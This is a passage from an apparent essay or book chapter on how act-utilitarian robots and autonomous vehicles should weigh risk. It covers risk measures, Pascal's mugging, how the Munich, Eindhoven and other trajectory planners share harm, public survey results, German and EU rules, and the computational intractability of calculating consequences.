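A designer can also keep different kinds of harm separate and choose a risk measure for each. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, does this with a rulebook, a set of rules of which some have priority over others. Two rules can also be equally important, or impossible to compare. Each rule *r* measures how badly a trajectory τ violates it in a given situation, and has its own risk measure ρ_r and tolerance γ_r. The score is

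r_risk(τ) = max{ρ_r(τ) − γ_r, 0}

so trajectories within the tolerance count as equally good. If one trajectory is worse than another on some rule, it can still rank as at least as good if it does better on a rule with higher priority. Wongpiromsarn proves that this never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

In the worked example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Avoiding collisions comes first, then keeping to the lane, then the flow of traffic and passenger comfort, which are not comparable with each other. The violation in a collision is the square of the speed at impact. Slowing down makes a pedestrian more likely to step out, because some take it as an invitation to cross:

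| Trajectory | Chance that someone steps out | Violation if someone does | Expected violation | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Move over 1 m | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

The best trajectory depends on the risk measure for collisions:

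- With a chance constraint that allows a collision probability of 0.001, the car keeps going.
- With a stricter chance constraint, it brakes hard, or moves over if the lane rule tolerates a metre.
- With CVaR over the worst 0.1% of cases and a tolerance between 175 and 225, it slows down gently.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure. Slowing down gently is a strange way to be cautious, since compared with keeping going it makes a collision ten times as likely and raises the expected violation almost eightfold. It does better under CVaR because the impact would be slightly slower.

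An act utilitarian would also object to the ranking of the rules. Moving over can cause a collision with an oncoming car, as happened when a Tesla in Romania swerved to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road. In the example, that danger counts only as a violation of the lower-ranked lane rule. The expected-harm sum would add injuries to the people in the oncoming car to injuries to the pedestrian. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk is another, broadly similar limit.

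### May an act utilitarian be cautious about lives?

Someone can reasonably prefer a certain million dollars to an even chance of two million, because the second million would improve her life less than the first. This reasoning doesn't apply to deaths, because for an act utilitarian the tenth death is as bad as the first. Extra caution about lives has to come from the rule that combines probabilities with values.

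The main argument for the plain average is that it leads to the fewest deaths over many independent choices. Suppose a fleet of driverless trucks can use either a tunnel or city streets. Each trip through the tunnel has a 1-in-a-million chance of a crash that kills ten people, and each trip through the streets has a 1-in-50,000 chance of killing one. A planner that gave enough weight to the worst case would choose the streets. Over a billion trips, the tunnel would kill about 10,000 people and the streets about 20,000. Chance would typically change either total by only a few hundred, so the tunnel is almost certain to kill fewer.

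Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the robot acts for. If it acts for its user, it should copy considered human judgement about single choices, which is often risk-averse. If it acts for the designer or regulator, who controls many robots, it should be risk-neutral in each choice because the combined results are almost certainly better. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) adds that designers can look for the driving styles that are safest together, while an individual must take other cars' behaviour as given.

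In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao extends the argument from repeated choices to moral decisions in general. He thinks the usual arguments fail to show that maximising expected value is better than following risk-averse rules. But he argues that if people consider the whole series of decisions they will make, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to maximise expected value every time.

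The argument is weaker when accidents are not independent. If a software update has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault that kills 10,000 people across a fleet, the expected toll is ten deaths, but there are too few such updates for the results to average out. A designer could accept the argument for ordinary trips and still want more caution about the update.

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, defends giving worse outcomes more weight than their probability. Number an action's outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. Her risk-weighted expected utility is

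REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome *i* or better, and *r* is a function representing the attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements over the worst outcome count for less than they do in ordinary expected utility. The most cautious version counts only the worst outcome, a rule known as maximin.

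Buchak compares a steady job with a utility of 4 to a start-up with a 20% chance of 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The start-up has an expected utility of 4.01. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.1, so a risk-averse person stays in the steady job. Buchak argues that utilities and probabilities alone don't determine how to combine the possible outcomes into one value, and that rationality permits more than one way of combining them.

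With harm as negative utility, this attitude makes little difference to the choice between carrying the wardrobe, which scores −0.0020, and dragging it, which scores −0.0019. For rare accidents, r(p) = p² roughly doubles every probability, which leaves most rankings unchanged. A robot using it would still send the trucks through the tunnel. CVaR is also a special case of Buchak's formula, with a much more extreme *r*. At the 1% level, *r* is zero up to a probability of 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

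Buchak's case for caution is stronger when one person chooses and another bears the risk. Suppose an acquaintance's shoulder hurts, and you can't tell whether he has a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would help a little or do nothing. He might reasonably choose heat for himself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In her view, if you don't know someone's attitude to risk, you should use the most cautious one that is still reasonable. A robot rarely knows what risks a stranger in the hallway would accept. In the inhaler example, however, the cautious choice for the visitor is risky for the resident, so this rule doesn't tell the robot whom to be cautious for.

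The objection to such caution is that more people die on average. Suppose a rescue robot has a safe plan that will certainly save one of two people. A bolder plan has an 89% chance of saving one, a 10% chance of saving both and a 1% chance of saving neither. The bolder plan saves 1.09 people on average, but with r(p) = p² it scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, against 1 for the safe plan. Over 100,000 rescues, about 9,000 more people would die if the robot always chose the safe plan than if it always chose the bolder one.

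The numbers have the structure of the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people's preferences conflict with expected utility. They also lead to a problem that Briggs (2015) discusses in a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*. Suppose a certain door has an 89% chance of being locked, and the bolder plan saves exactly one person if it is. If the robot checks and finds the door locked, the plans are equally good. If it finds the door open, the bolder plan has a 10-in-11 chance of saving both people and scores 1.65. The robot therefore never prefers the safe plan after checking, even though it prefers that plan before. Because it knows it would choose the bolder plan if the door were open, it would even give up something to avoid finding out, whereas a robot that maximises expected utility never has a reason to avoid free information.

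Buchak replies that an agent can either settle on a plan at the start and keep to it or take its own later choices into account. As Briggs reports, the second kind of agent will indeed pay to avoid information, but Buchak denies that this makes it irrational. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* also applies the formula to whole societies, giving extra weight to the worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that the resulting rule can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences and choices that are certain to produce a worse distribution.

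An act utilitarian can be risk-averse without contradiction, because ranking outcomes by total welfare doesn't determine how to choose between gambles. In the discussion of *Longtermism risk and extinction*, one contributor accepts that a utilitarian can consistently ignore other people's attitudes to risk, but thinks this is the wrong moral view. A utilitarian who takes those attitudes into account has to accept more expected deaths. This is hard to justify for a fleet making millions of separate trips, because the extra deaths are almost certain to happen.

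### When tiny probabilities dominate the sum

Expected harm can also give rare disasters too much influence. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if there is any fixed chance that he is telling the truth, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected utility.

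The same trick works with threats. Suppose a man tells a household robot that he will poison a million people unless it gives him the car keys. If the robot puts the chance that he will do it at 1 in a billion, refusing has an expected harm of 0.001 deaths, more than any action in the inhaler example. If he threatens a billion people instead and the probability stays the same, the expected harm rises to one death.

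One answer is that the probability should fall as the number of claimed victims grows, since few people can kill a billion others. This works if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises. But a robot that followed this rule strictly might dismiss even strong evidence of a very large disaster.

Another answer is to put an upper limit on utility. For example, the harm of *n* deaths could be 1,000 × (1 − e^(−n/1000)), which never exceeds 1,000. The man then cannot raise the expected harm above 1,000 times the probability that he is telling the truth. But the limit makes the robot reckless about the largest disasters, because a thousand deaths count as 632 and ten thousand count as almost 1,000. The robot would prefer an even chance of 10,000 deaths, with an expected harm of about 500, to the certainty of 1,000 deaths.

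A third proposal is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below a threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, identifies three costs, which a threshold of 1 in a million can illustrate:

- The choice depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes. A 3-in-a-million chance of a scald counts, but it disappears if the software lists scalds to the face, arm, hand and leg separately, each with a quarter of that probability.
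- The robot is indifferent between a 1-in-2-million chance of killing someone and a 1-in-2-billion chance.
- It is also indifferent between a 1-in-2-million chance of killing one person and the same chance of killing a hundred.

Small risks also add up across a fleet. A thousand robots making 20 trips a day make 7.3 million trips a year. If each trip had a 1-in-2-million chance of killing someone, and the robots' harm estimates left out that risk because it was so small, the fleet would kill three or four people a year on average.

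Most of these difficulties disappear when a robot can harm only the people nearby. With four people in the house, no outcome can involve more than four deaths, so an outcome with a probability of 1 in a billion adds at most 0.000000004 to the expected harm. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the difference in expected harm between passing the visitor slowly and passing her fast. This limit comes from the number of people present, so every death still counts in full.

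The designer can also ignore rare outcomes safely by limiting their total probability instead of the probability of each one. The error in expected harm is then at most that total times the number of people at risk. Dividing scalds into four kinds makes no difference, because their probabilities still add up to the same total. In the house with four people, ignoring a thousand outcomes that each have a probability of 1 in a billion would cause an error of at most 0.000004 in expected harm.

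Sometimes many people are at risk. If lighting a stove near a gas leak had a 1-in-a-million chance of killing all 200 people in an apartment block, the expected harm would be 0.0002, nearly as much as the total for passing the visitor slowly. The robot should count that risk, and a tenfold error in the probability could change what it ought to do. Spoken warnings are harder to handle. A designer could stop the man from getting the car keys by making the robot disregard any claim about a disaster it can't detect, but the robot would then also disregard a resident who reported smelling gas.

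## How the risk is shared among people

The expected-harm sum depends on how much harm an action does, but not on who bears it. Suppose a robot has two ways of getting past two people. Option X gives one of them an expected harm of 0.010 and the other 0.001, while option Y gives each of them 0.006:

| | Option X | Option Y | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm | 0.011 | 0.012 | X |
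| Difference between the two people | 0.009 | 0 | Y |
| Expected harm of the person at greater risk | 0.010 | 0.006 | Y |

A robot that minimises total expected harm chooses option X, but someone who cares about equality, or about the person at greater risk, would choose option Y.

An act utilitarian can answer that option Y does more harm. If severity is measured as a fraction of a death, 100,000 such choices would cause harm equivalent to 1,100 deaths with option X and 1,200 with option Y. The unequal risks may also even out over time. If everyone is equally likely to be in either position on each occasion, each person's average expected harm under option X is 0.0055, so option X is safer for everyone in the long run.

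This answer fails if the same people are always at greater risk. When a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the person outside the car is nearly always hurt worse. Someone who never drives could therefore be better off over her whole life under a rule that chose option Y, even though more people would get hurt overall.

### The Munich planner

The Munich planner of Geisslinger and colleagues considers both the total risk and how the car's choice divides it among road users. It works in four steps:

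1. It generates many trajectories that the car could follow from its current state, and estimates every road user's risk on each one.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four validity levels. To be fully valid, a trajectory must, among other things, stay below a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that contains any.
4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost for one time step and then starts again.

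For example, if overtaking a cyclist would exceed the maximum acceptable risk, the car stays behind the cyclist. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner still chooses one, so the limit can't freeze the car as a strict chance constraint can. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value for the limit. They suggest the safety of today's human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand considerably more safety from automated vehicles.

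For valid trajectories, the cost adds together risk, discomfort and slow progress. If there are no valid trajectories, only risk counts. The risk cost is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

The w's are weights and the four J's represent ethical principles. (The preprint prints J_B again in the last term, but the text makes clear that it should be J_R.) With *n* road users, where R_i is the risk to road user *i* and H_i is the harm a collision would do to her, the terms are:

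| Principle | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | J_B = Σ R_i / n | Average risk |
| Equality | J_E = Σ \|R_i − R_j\| / (n(n − 1)/2), over all pairs | Average difference in risk between two road users |
| Maximin | J_M = (largest H_i)^γ, with γ ≥ 1 | The worst possible injury, however unlikely |
| Responsibility | J_R = Σ r_i R_i, with r_i from 0 to just under 1 | Risk to people who are responsible for the danger |

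The Bayes term is the utilitarian one, since the trajectory with the lowest average risk also has the lowest total risk. In the opening example, the Bayes term is 0.0055 for option X and 0.006 for option Y, while the equality term is 0.009 for X and 0 for Y. If these were the only two terms, an equality weight of just 6% of the Bayes weight would make the planner choose Y.

The maximin term doesn't help to choose between X and Y if all the possible injuries are equally severe, because it ignores probability. It can also favour a much more dangerous trajectory. Suppose one trajectory has a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.2, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision with a harm of 0.3. The maximin term favours the first because its possible harm is lower. If the planner adds this term to the Bayes term with equal weight and γ = 1, the totals are 0.21 and 0.30, so it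 chooses the first trajectory. The exponent γ is meant to reduce this effect. With γ = 5, the totals are about 0.010 and 0.002, so the planner chooses the second, safer trajectory.

### Responsibility for the danger

The responsibility term reduces the weight given to a responsible person's risk. If a pedestrian has a responsibility of 0.5, a risk of 0.010 to him counts as 0.005 in the Bayes term. This requires dividing J_R by the number of road users, as J_B is, but the printed formula omits this. Without the division, a responsibility of 0.6 for one of two road users would give his risk a negative weight, so the planner would count an increase in his risk as a benefit. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they say the planner should never try to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

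They assign responsibility on three grounds:

- Someone who breaks a traffic rule is responsible for the danger this creates. To detect it, the planner calculates the area that each road user can reach both physically and legally. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user either can't get there or is breaking a rule.
- Drivers of motor vehicles always have a small responsibility that depends on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more risk into traffic.
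- A driver who could have avoided a collision more easily is more responsible for it, like one who runs into the car in front.

For an act utilitarian, a broken leg is equally bad whether or not the pedestrian crossed on red. Responsibility can matter only through its effects on behaviour. Geisslinger and colleagues give one such reason to consider it, since pedestrians may start walking in front of automated cars knowing the cars will stop. But discounting the harm to these pedestrians would deter only those who knew about the discount, and it would also apply to small children. Geisslinger and colleagues accept the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that responsibility can be extremely complicated. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing danger, and the car can't distinguish between the two.

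### What the Munich simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others made by hand to be dangerous. The "selfish" planner minimised only the risk to the car, and the "standard" planner ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared only the 100 highest for each group of road users.

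The ethical and selfish planners, which both took account of risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The car's own risk was similar under the two, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, had much lower risks under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still had higher risks than the car. The planners differed less in the injuries from simulated crashes, and the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk model.

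The tests left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. The other principles had equal weights, which Geisslinger and colleagues offer only as an example. They want society to agree on the weights and plan to ask road users for their preferences.

The tests also didn't include a planner that used only the Bayes term. Such a planner would protect pedestrians much better than a selfish one, because it would count their injuries. The results therefore show that counting everyone's risk helps, but not that the equality and maximin terms add anything.

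### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the Munich planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise their objection as being that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles directly oppose each other in some situations. Maximin is plausibly one of the principles taken out of context. It comes from John Rawls's theory of justice, which concerns the basic institutions of a society, whereas the planner applies it to the worst injury that a single manoeuvre could cause.

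The principles can conflict. Suppose two people have risks of 0.010 and 0.001, and the Bayes and equality terms have equal weights. The two terms add up to 0.0055 + 0.009 = 0.0145. If the car raises the safer person's risk to 0.010, the sum falls to 0.010 + 0 = 0.010. These terms would therefore favour making one person's risk ten times as high without helping the other, which philosophers call levelling down. Levelling down never lowers the weighted sum if the equality weight is at most half the Bayes weight, but the simulations used equal weights.

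Kirchmair and Paulo have since published their own proposals in a book, *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, they make reducing risk the overarching principle. They also want cars to put people before property, ignore personal characteristics, save the greater number, respect traffic rules and interfere as little as possible. When moral theories and public opinion don't give a clear answer, they use human rights as a tie-breaker. This gives the principles some order, but Hölzer objects that several policies can pass the human-rights test, in which case it doesn't break the tie.

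Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, mention a similar complaint that it isn't clear how the designers of such planners chose the principles, how the planners resolve conflicts or how the results fit the law. Their method scores a trajectory by how well it serves each person's reasons. They tested it on a car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h on a road where overtaking is illegal. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. Each person gets a weight, and the score falls to zero if any weight is zero.

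When the driver and the cyclist had equal weights, the method ranked the trajectory that passed closest to the cyclist as the best of four and staying behind her as the worst. Equal weights for people therefore don't guarantee a reasonable balance between their interests. The method scored both people's concerns from 0 to 1, although the driver could only lose time and the cyclist could get hurt. On a common scale of harm, a few seconds' delay would count for far less than an injury.

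### Three policies in one emergency

de Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, compared three ways of sharing harm when a collision is unavoidable. Their simulated car normally follows a policy from a Markov decision process, without any ethical rules. If every available action leads to a collision, it switches to one of three ethical policies. All three measure harm by how much a road user's velocity changes, multiplied by a number for that road user's vulnerability, and average it over the possible results of each action:

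- The utilitarian policy minimises the sum of everyone's expected harm.
- The Rawlsian policy finds the action with the most equal expected harms, as measured by their standard deviation. It then reduces the largest expected harm as far as it can without raising anyone else's.
- The egalitarian policy multiplies each road user's expected harm by a measure of how far it is from the average, and minimises the sum of the products. The published figures fit the formula Σ (h_i − h̄)² × h_i, where h_i is a road user's expected harm and h̄ is the average.

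In the test, two pedestrians step into the road, and the car moves into the opposite lane to avoid them. An oncoming vehicle then suddenly appears in front of it. The policies chose actions with the following expected harms:

| Policy | Car | Oncoming vehicle | First pedestrian | Second pedestrian | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Rawlsian | 0.4 | 0.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 9.5 |
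| Egalitarian | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 10.8 |

The car hit a pedestrian under all three policies, at 3.1 m/s with the utilitarian policy, 4 m/s with the Rawlsian and 4.5 m/s with the egalitarian. However, the estimated harm of the same action differs between policies, probably because it includes later collisions that depend on what the policy would do next.

The egalitarian policy's choice is a clear case of levelling down. It chose to accelerate, although steering the same way at a steady speed would have been better for all four road users, with expected harms of 0.4, 0.7, 4.7 and 0. The policy chooses the lower score, and accelerating scored 46.1 while the steady speed scored 50.0. Accelerating scored lower because hitting the second pedestrian as well raises the average harm, which brings it closer to the first pedestrian's harm. De Moura and colleagues acknowledge that this policy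 had the worst consequences and suggest that another formula might work better.

The choice to hit a pedestrian also depends on the vulnerability numbers, which are set to 1 for everyone because the fatality data used showed no clear difference at such low speeds. With equal vulnerability, a velocity change of 7 m/s for someone in a car counts as worse than one of 4 m/s for someone on foot. Based on the five actions in its table, even the utilitarian policy would choose to hit the oncoming vehicle if a pedestrian were more than about 2.4 times as vulnerable as a vehicle's occupants. The policies also count each vehicle as one road user, however many people are in it, whereas an act utilitarian would have to count everyone inside.

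### Risk as other road users would estimate it

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that other people may be less certain of where the car will go and may have more to lose in a collision, and that the planner accounts for neither difference. They are right about the uncertainty, but the planner's injury equation does calculate harm separately for each party.

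The Eindhoven planner can minimise one of three cost functions. The egoistic cost uses the risk from the car's point of view, the altruistic cost uses the risk from the other road users' points of view, and the collective cost is the average of the two. In each case the planner also tries to follow its route at the intended speed.

They tested these costs in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other costs, for low, moderate and high uncertainty about the car. Compared with the egoistic cost, the collective cost reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the risk to the car by 7.5% to 8.7%.

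The altruistic cost function led to the highest combined risk. It put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective cost function did. At the T-junction with high uncertainty, the altruistic car travelled less far on average than the egoistic car (46 m compared with 52 m), but its average distance to the nearest vehicle was also smaller (3.6 m compared with 4.1 m). An act utilitarian would expect a car that ignores its own passengers to do badly, because their injuries count as much as anyone else's.

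Taking other people's views into account didn't always make the car drive more cautiously. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the others had little uncertainty about its movements. When their uncertainty was moderate or high, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap.

These results depend on several assumptions besides the hand-set levels of uncertainty:

- Everyone in a scenario has the same level of uncertainty about the car, though in real traffic one driver may see it clearly and another not at all.
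- Other road users expect the car, on average, to do exactly what it plans to do. A driver who has no idea that the car is about to turn doesn't fit this assumption.
- The car can't change the risk that other road users pose to each other. In reality, a car that brakes suddenly can cause a collision between two vehicles behind it.
- Severity depends on the energy of the collision, and the calculation uses nearly the same speeds from both points of view. The test therefore says little about collisions in which one party would be hurt much more than the other.

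The results are also estimates of risk, not counts of crashes, and the collective planner did best on the measure it was designed to minimise. An act utilitarian cares about the probability of a crash given all the available evidence. Another driver's uncertainty is part of this evidence, because a driver who doesn't see the car is less likely to get out of its way. His uncertainty can also harm him directly if he gets a fright. But if the available evidence establishes that the car will miss him, his uncertainty doesn't make an injury more likely.

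### What people endorse

People don't seem to judge accidents by the number of injuries alone. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked Americans on the online platform Mechanical Turk to program a car for an emergency in a tunnel. The car could swerve into a wall and endanger its driver, or drive on and endanger five pedestrians. Each choice had a stated probability of serious injury or death, whereas most earlier studies had made death certain.

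In the first experiment, with 94 participants, the risk was the same for the driver and the pedestrians, and ranged from 10% to 90%. People were slightly less willing to swerve when the risk was high. Someone who minimised expected harm would always swerve, because the expected harm to five people is greater than the expected harm to one person at the same risk.

In the second experiment, 276 participants faced every combination of 10%, 50% and 90% injury risks for the driver and the pedestrians. They swerved more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher and less often when the driver's was higher. de Melo and colleagues call swerving the utilitarian choice, but acknowledge in a note that this label can be wrong when the pedestrians' risk is low. If the driver's risk is 90% and each pedestrian's is 10%, swerving injures 0.9 people on average and driving on injures 0.5. If the driver's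 risk is 50% and each pedestrian's is 10%, both choices have the same expected harm. Swerving has the lower expected harm in the other seven combinations.

In the third experiment, 111 people said how high the pedestrians' risk would have to be before the car should swerve. The average answer rose with the driver's risk but was always below it. This shows some concern for the greater number, but a utilitarian would set the threshold at a fifth of the driver's risk. For a driver's risk of 50%, someone who answered 40% would give the driver four times as much weight as a pedestrian.

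De Melo and colleagues report that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) that many people approve of cars that save the most lives, even at the passenger's expense, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Gogoll and Müller (2017) compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cars protected the greater number, but each owner gains by having a car that protects her. They conclude that an outside institution should impose the utilitarian setting rather than let owners choose.

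The fourth experiment tested whether people behave this way. The driver's risk was always 90%, and 200 participants first learned what share of other drivers had supposedly swerved. One group heard 55% to 85%, depending on the pedestrians' risk, and the other heard 5% to 35%. The first group swerved more often, but many people in the second group also swerved. The other drivers were a computer script and nobody was in danger, so the experiment can't show what people would do with their own cars. It does suggest that their choices would depend partly on what other people's cars did.

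How researchers ask the question can have an even larger effect. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million responses from around the world, but always made people choose whom to save. Bigman and Gray (2020) added an option to treat everyone equally. According to Hölzer, the share who preferred to save someone of high social status then fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. But 53.1% still wanted to spare people obeying the traffic rules.

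Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants still preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equality, but Hölzer checked the supplementary data and believes that these figures are swapped. If he is right, most people in the study did not want the car to favour the larger group, which would weaken the claim that the public prefers the utilitarian rule.

Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krügel and Uhl on smaller risks in ordinary driving, which found that people accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of others. The collective planner similarly raised the car's own risk a little to reduce everyone else's.

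### German and European rules

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving restricts how a car may choose between people. According to Hölzer (December 2025), the Act sets three requirements for the car's accident-avoidance system. It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must account for their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

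A planner doesn't meet the last requirement if it gives a young person's death a higher severity than an old person's. It is less clear whether the planner may use someone's frailty to predict a worse injury. In the hallway example, this would only make a robot slow down for the frail visitor. But if a car steered away from a frail person and towards a stronger one, the stronger person could complain that the car had treated them differently because of a personal characteristic. The Munich planner avoids this question by leaving out personal characteristics.

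For cars that steer themselves in a lane while a driver remains available, UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It is binding in the European Union through EU vehicle law. Hölzer lists three conditions under which a car may swerve to avoid an imminent collision:

1. Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the car's occupants and other road users.
2. The car won't collide with another vehicle or person in its predicted path.
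3. The car won't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

These conditions can rule out the action with the least expected harm. Suppose swerving would reduce a pedestrian's expected harm from 0.20 to 0.01 but raise the passengers' from 0.001 to 0.002. The total would fall from 0.201 to 0.012. But if the first condition applies to each group separately, the car is not allowed to swerve, because that would make its passengers less safe.

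Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that braking should be the default in any case. A car that swerves has to predict how everyone nearby will react, and if it leaves the road it may roll over or hit something it hasn't detected. An act utilitarian would include these dangers in the expected harm of swerving instead of excluding the option. But if the estimates for swerving are much less reliable than those for braking, the utilitarian also has a reason to prefer braking, because the planner would tend to swerve when it had underestimated the danger (the optimiser's curse).

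Official advice goes further than these rules on how to share risk. The European Commission's expert group made 20 recommendations in 2020. Geisslinger and colleagues report that the group treats dilemmas as an extreme case of ordinary risk management and calls for shared ethical principles to guide that management. The group also wants pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. The German ethics code for automated driving likewise supports balancing risks. None of this advice specifies how much weight a designer should give equality, or how much total harm to accept for its sake.

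A car can also treat people unequally without any rule requiring it. Hölzer points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small, and that a detection system may miss people who are rare in its training data. Current systems can't reliably recognise someone's age or gender, and sometimes can't count the people in front of them. A planner may give everyone it detects the same weight and still protect some people less, because its sum omits harm to anyone it hasn't detected. Designers can find such differences only if they test detection separately for different groups, for example by height or skin tone.

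## Consequences too many or too distant to calculate

The calculations so far have covered a few people over a few seconds or minutes, but act utilitarianism counts an action's effects on everyone for as long as they last. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued in 2000 that no machine could calculate all of those effects. Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, recalls that he began by asking whether a computer could run a theory such as Kant's or Bentham's. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, repeat the objection that key ethical principles appear to be computationally intractable, because any action has "essentially limitless" consequences. They also ask how a theory that no computer can run could guide people.

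Cloos's reply that utilitarianism is a criterion for judging actions, not a procedure for choosing them, answers the objection to the theory, since an action can be the best one available even if nobody can work that out. But the robot still needs a procedure, and its designers need a reason to believe that the procedure usually picks actions that are good by the criterion.

Cloos admitted that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially and that accounting for every combination would be impossible. He could expect the first Utilibot to find the best policy only because he limited it to a single user in a laboratory home. That policy may or may not be best in a real house, depending on what those limits leave out. We can't resolve this by distinguishing utilitarianism as a criterion of right action from utilitarianism as a decision procedure.

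One way to measure how much expected harm a robot's planning shortcuts add is to record situations it has met, run a much slower and more thorough planner on them overnight, and compare the expected harm of the two planners' choices. This does not test the assumptions that both planners share.

### Counting the plans

A robot with ten possible actions at each of twenty steps can follow 10²⁰ different sequences. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. If each step lasts half a second, the sequences cover only ten seconds. Winfield's robot also looked ten seconds ahead, but it simulated single moves instead of sequences, so the number of possibilities did not multiply with each step.

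Chance makes the number of possible plans much larger, because a good plan has to depend on what the robot sees. Suppose the robot sees one of two things after each action, such as the visitor stepping aside or standing still. A complete plan must then name an action for every possible history of observations. Over twenty steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 such histories, so with ten actions to choose from at each step, there are 10^1,048,575 possible plans.

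### What complexity theory says

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square, and intractable if the work grows exponentially or faster.

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, has applied this theory to ethics. He starts by giving the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly returns the total value of any plan's consequences. The machine only has to ask about each plan and pick the best. The number of questions depends on what counts as a plan:

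| Actions available | One action | Any set of actions | Any set, in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The machine has to evaluate whole sets of actions because actions can interact. Mopping the floor and calling the user to dinner may each be harmless, but doing both can cause a fall. The order also matters, since it is safer to call her first and mop after she has sat down. Choosing the plan with the best consequences is therefore intractable even with perfect foresight, unless the plans are short or the actions don't affect each other.

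Without an oracle, the machine also has to predict the consequences. Stenseke considers Bayesian networks like the one for the wet floor. In general, calculating an exact probability in such a network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Approximating the probability to a guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. But the difficulty depends greatly on the network's shape. In a chain of 50 yes-or-no variables, where each depends only on the one before, the calculation takes about 200 steps, while going through every combination of values would mean checking about 10¹⁵.

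There is also a fast approximation for networks that contain no conditional probabilities close to zero, but it doesn't help much with accidents. The chance of falling on a dry floor was 0.0002 in the mopping example, and a network of household dangers would contain many probabilities that small.

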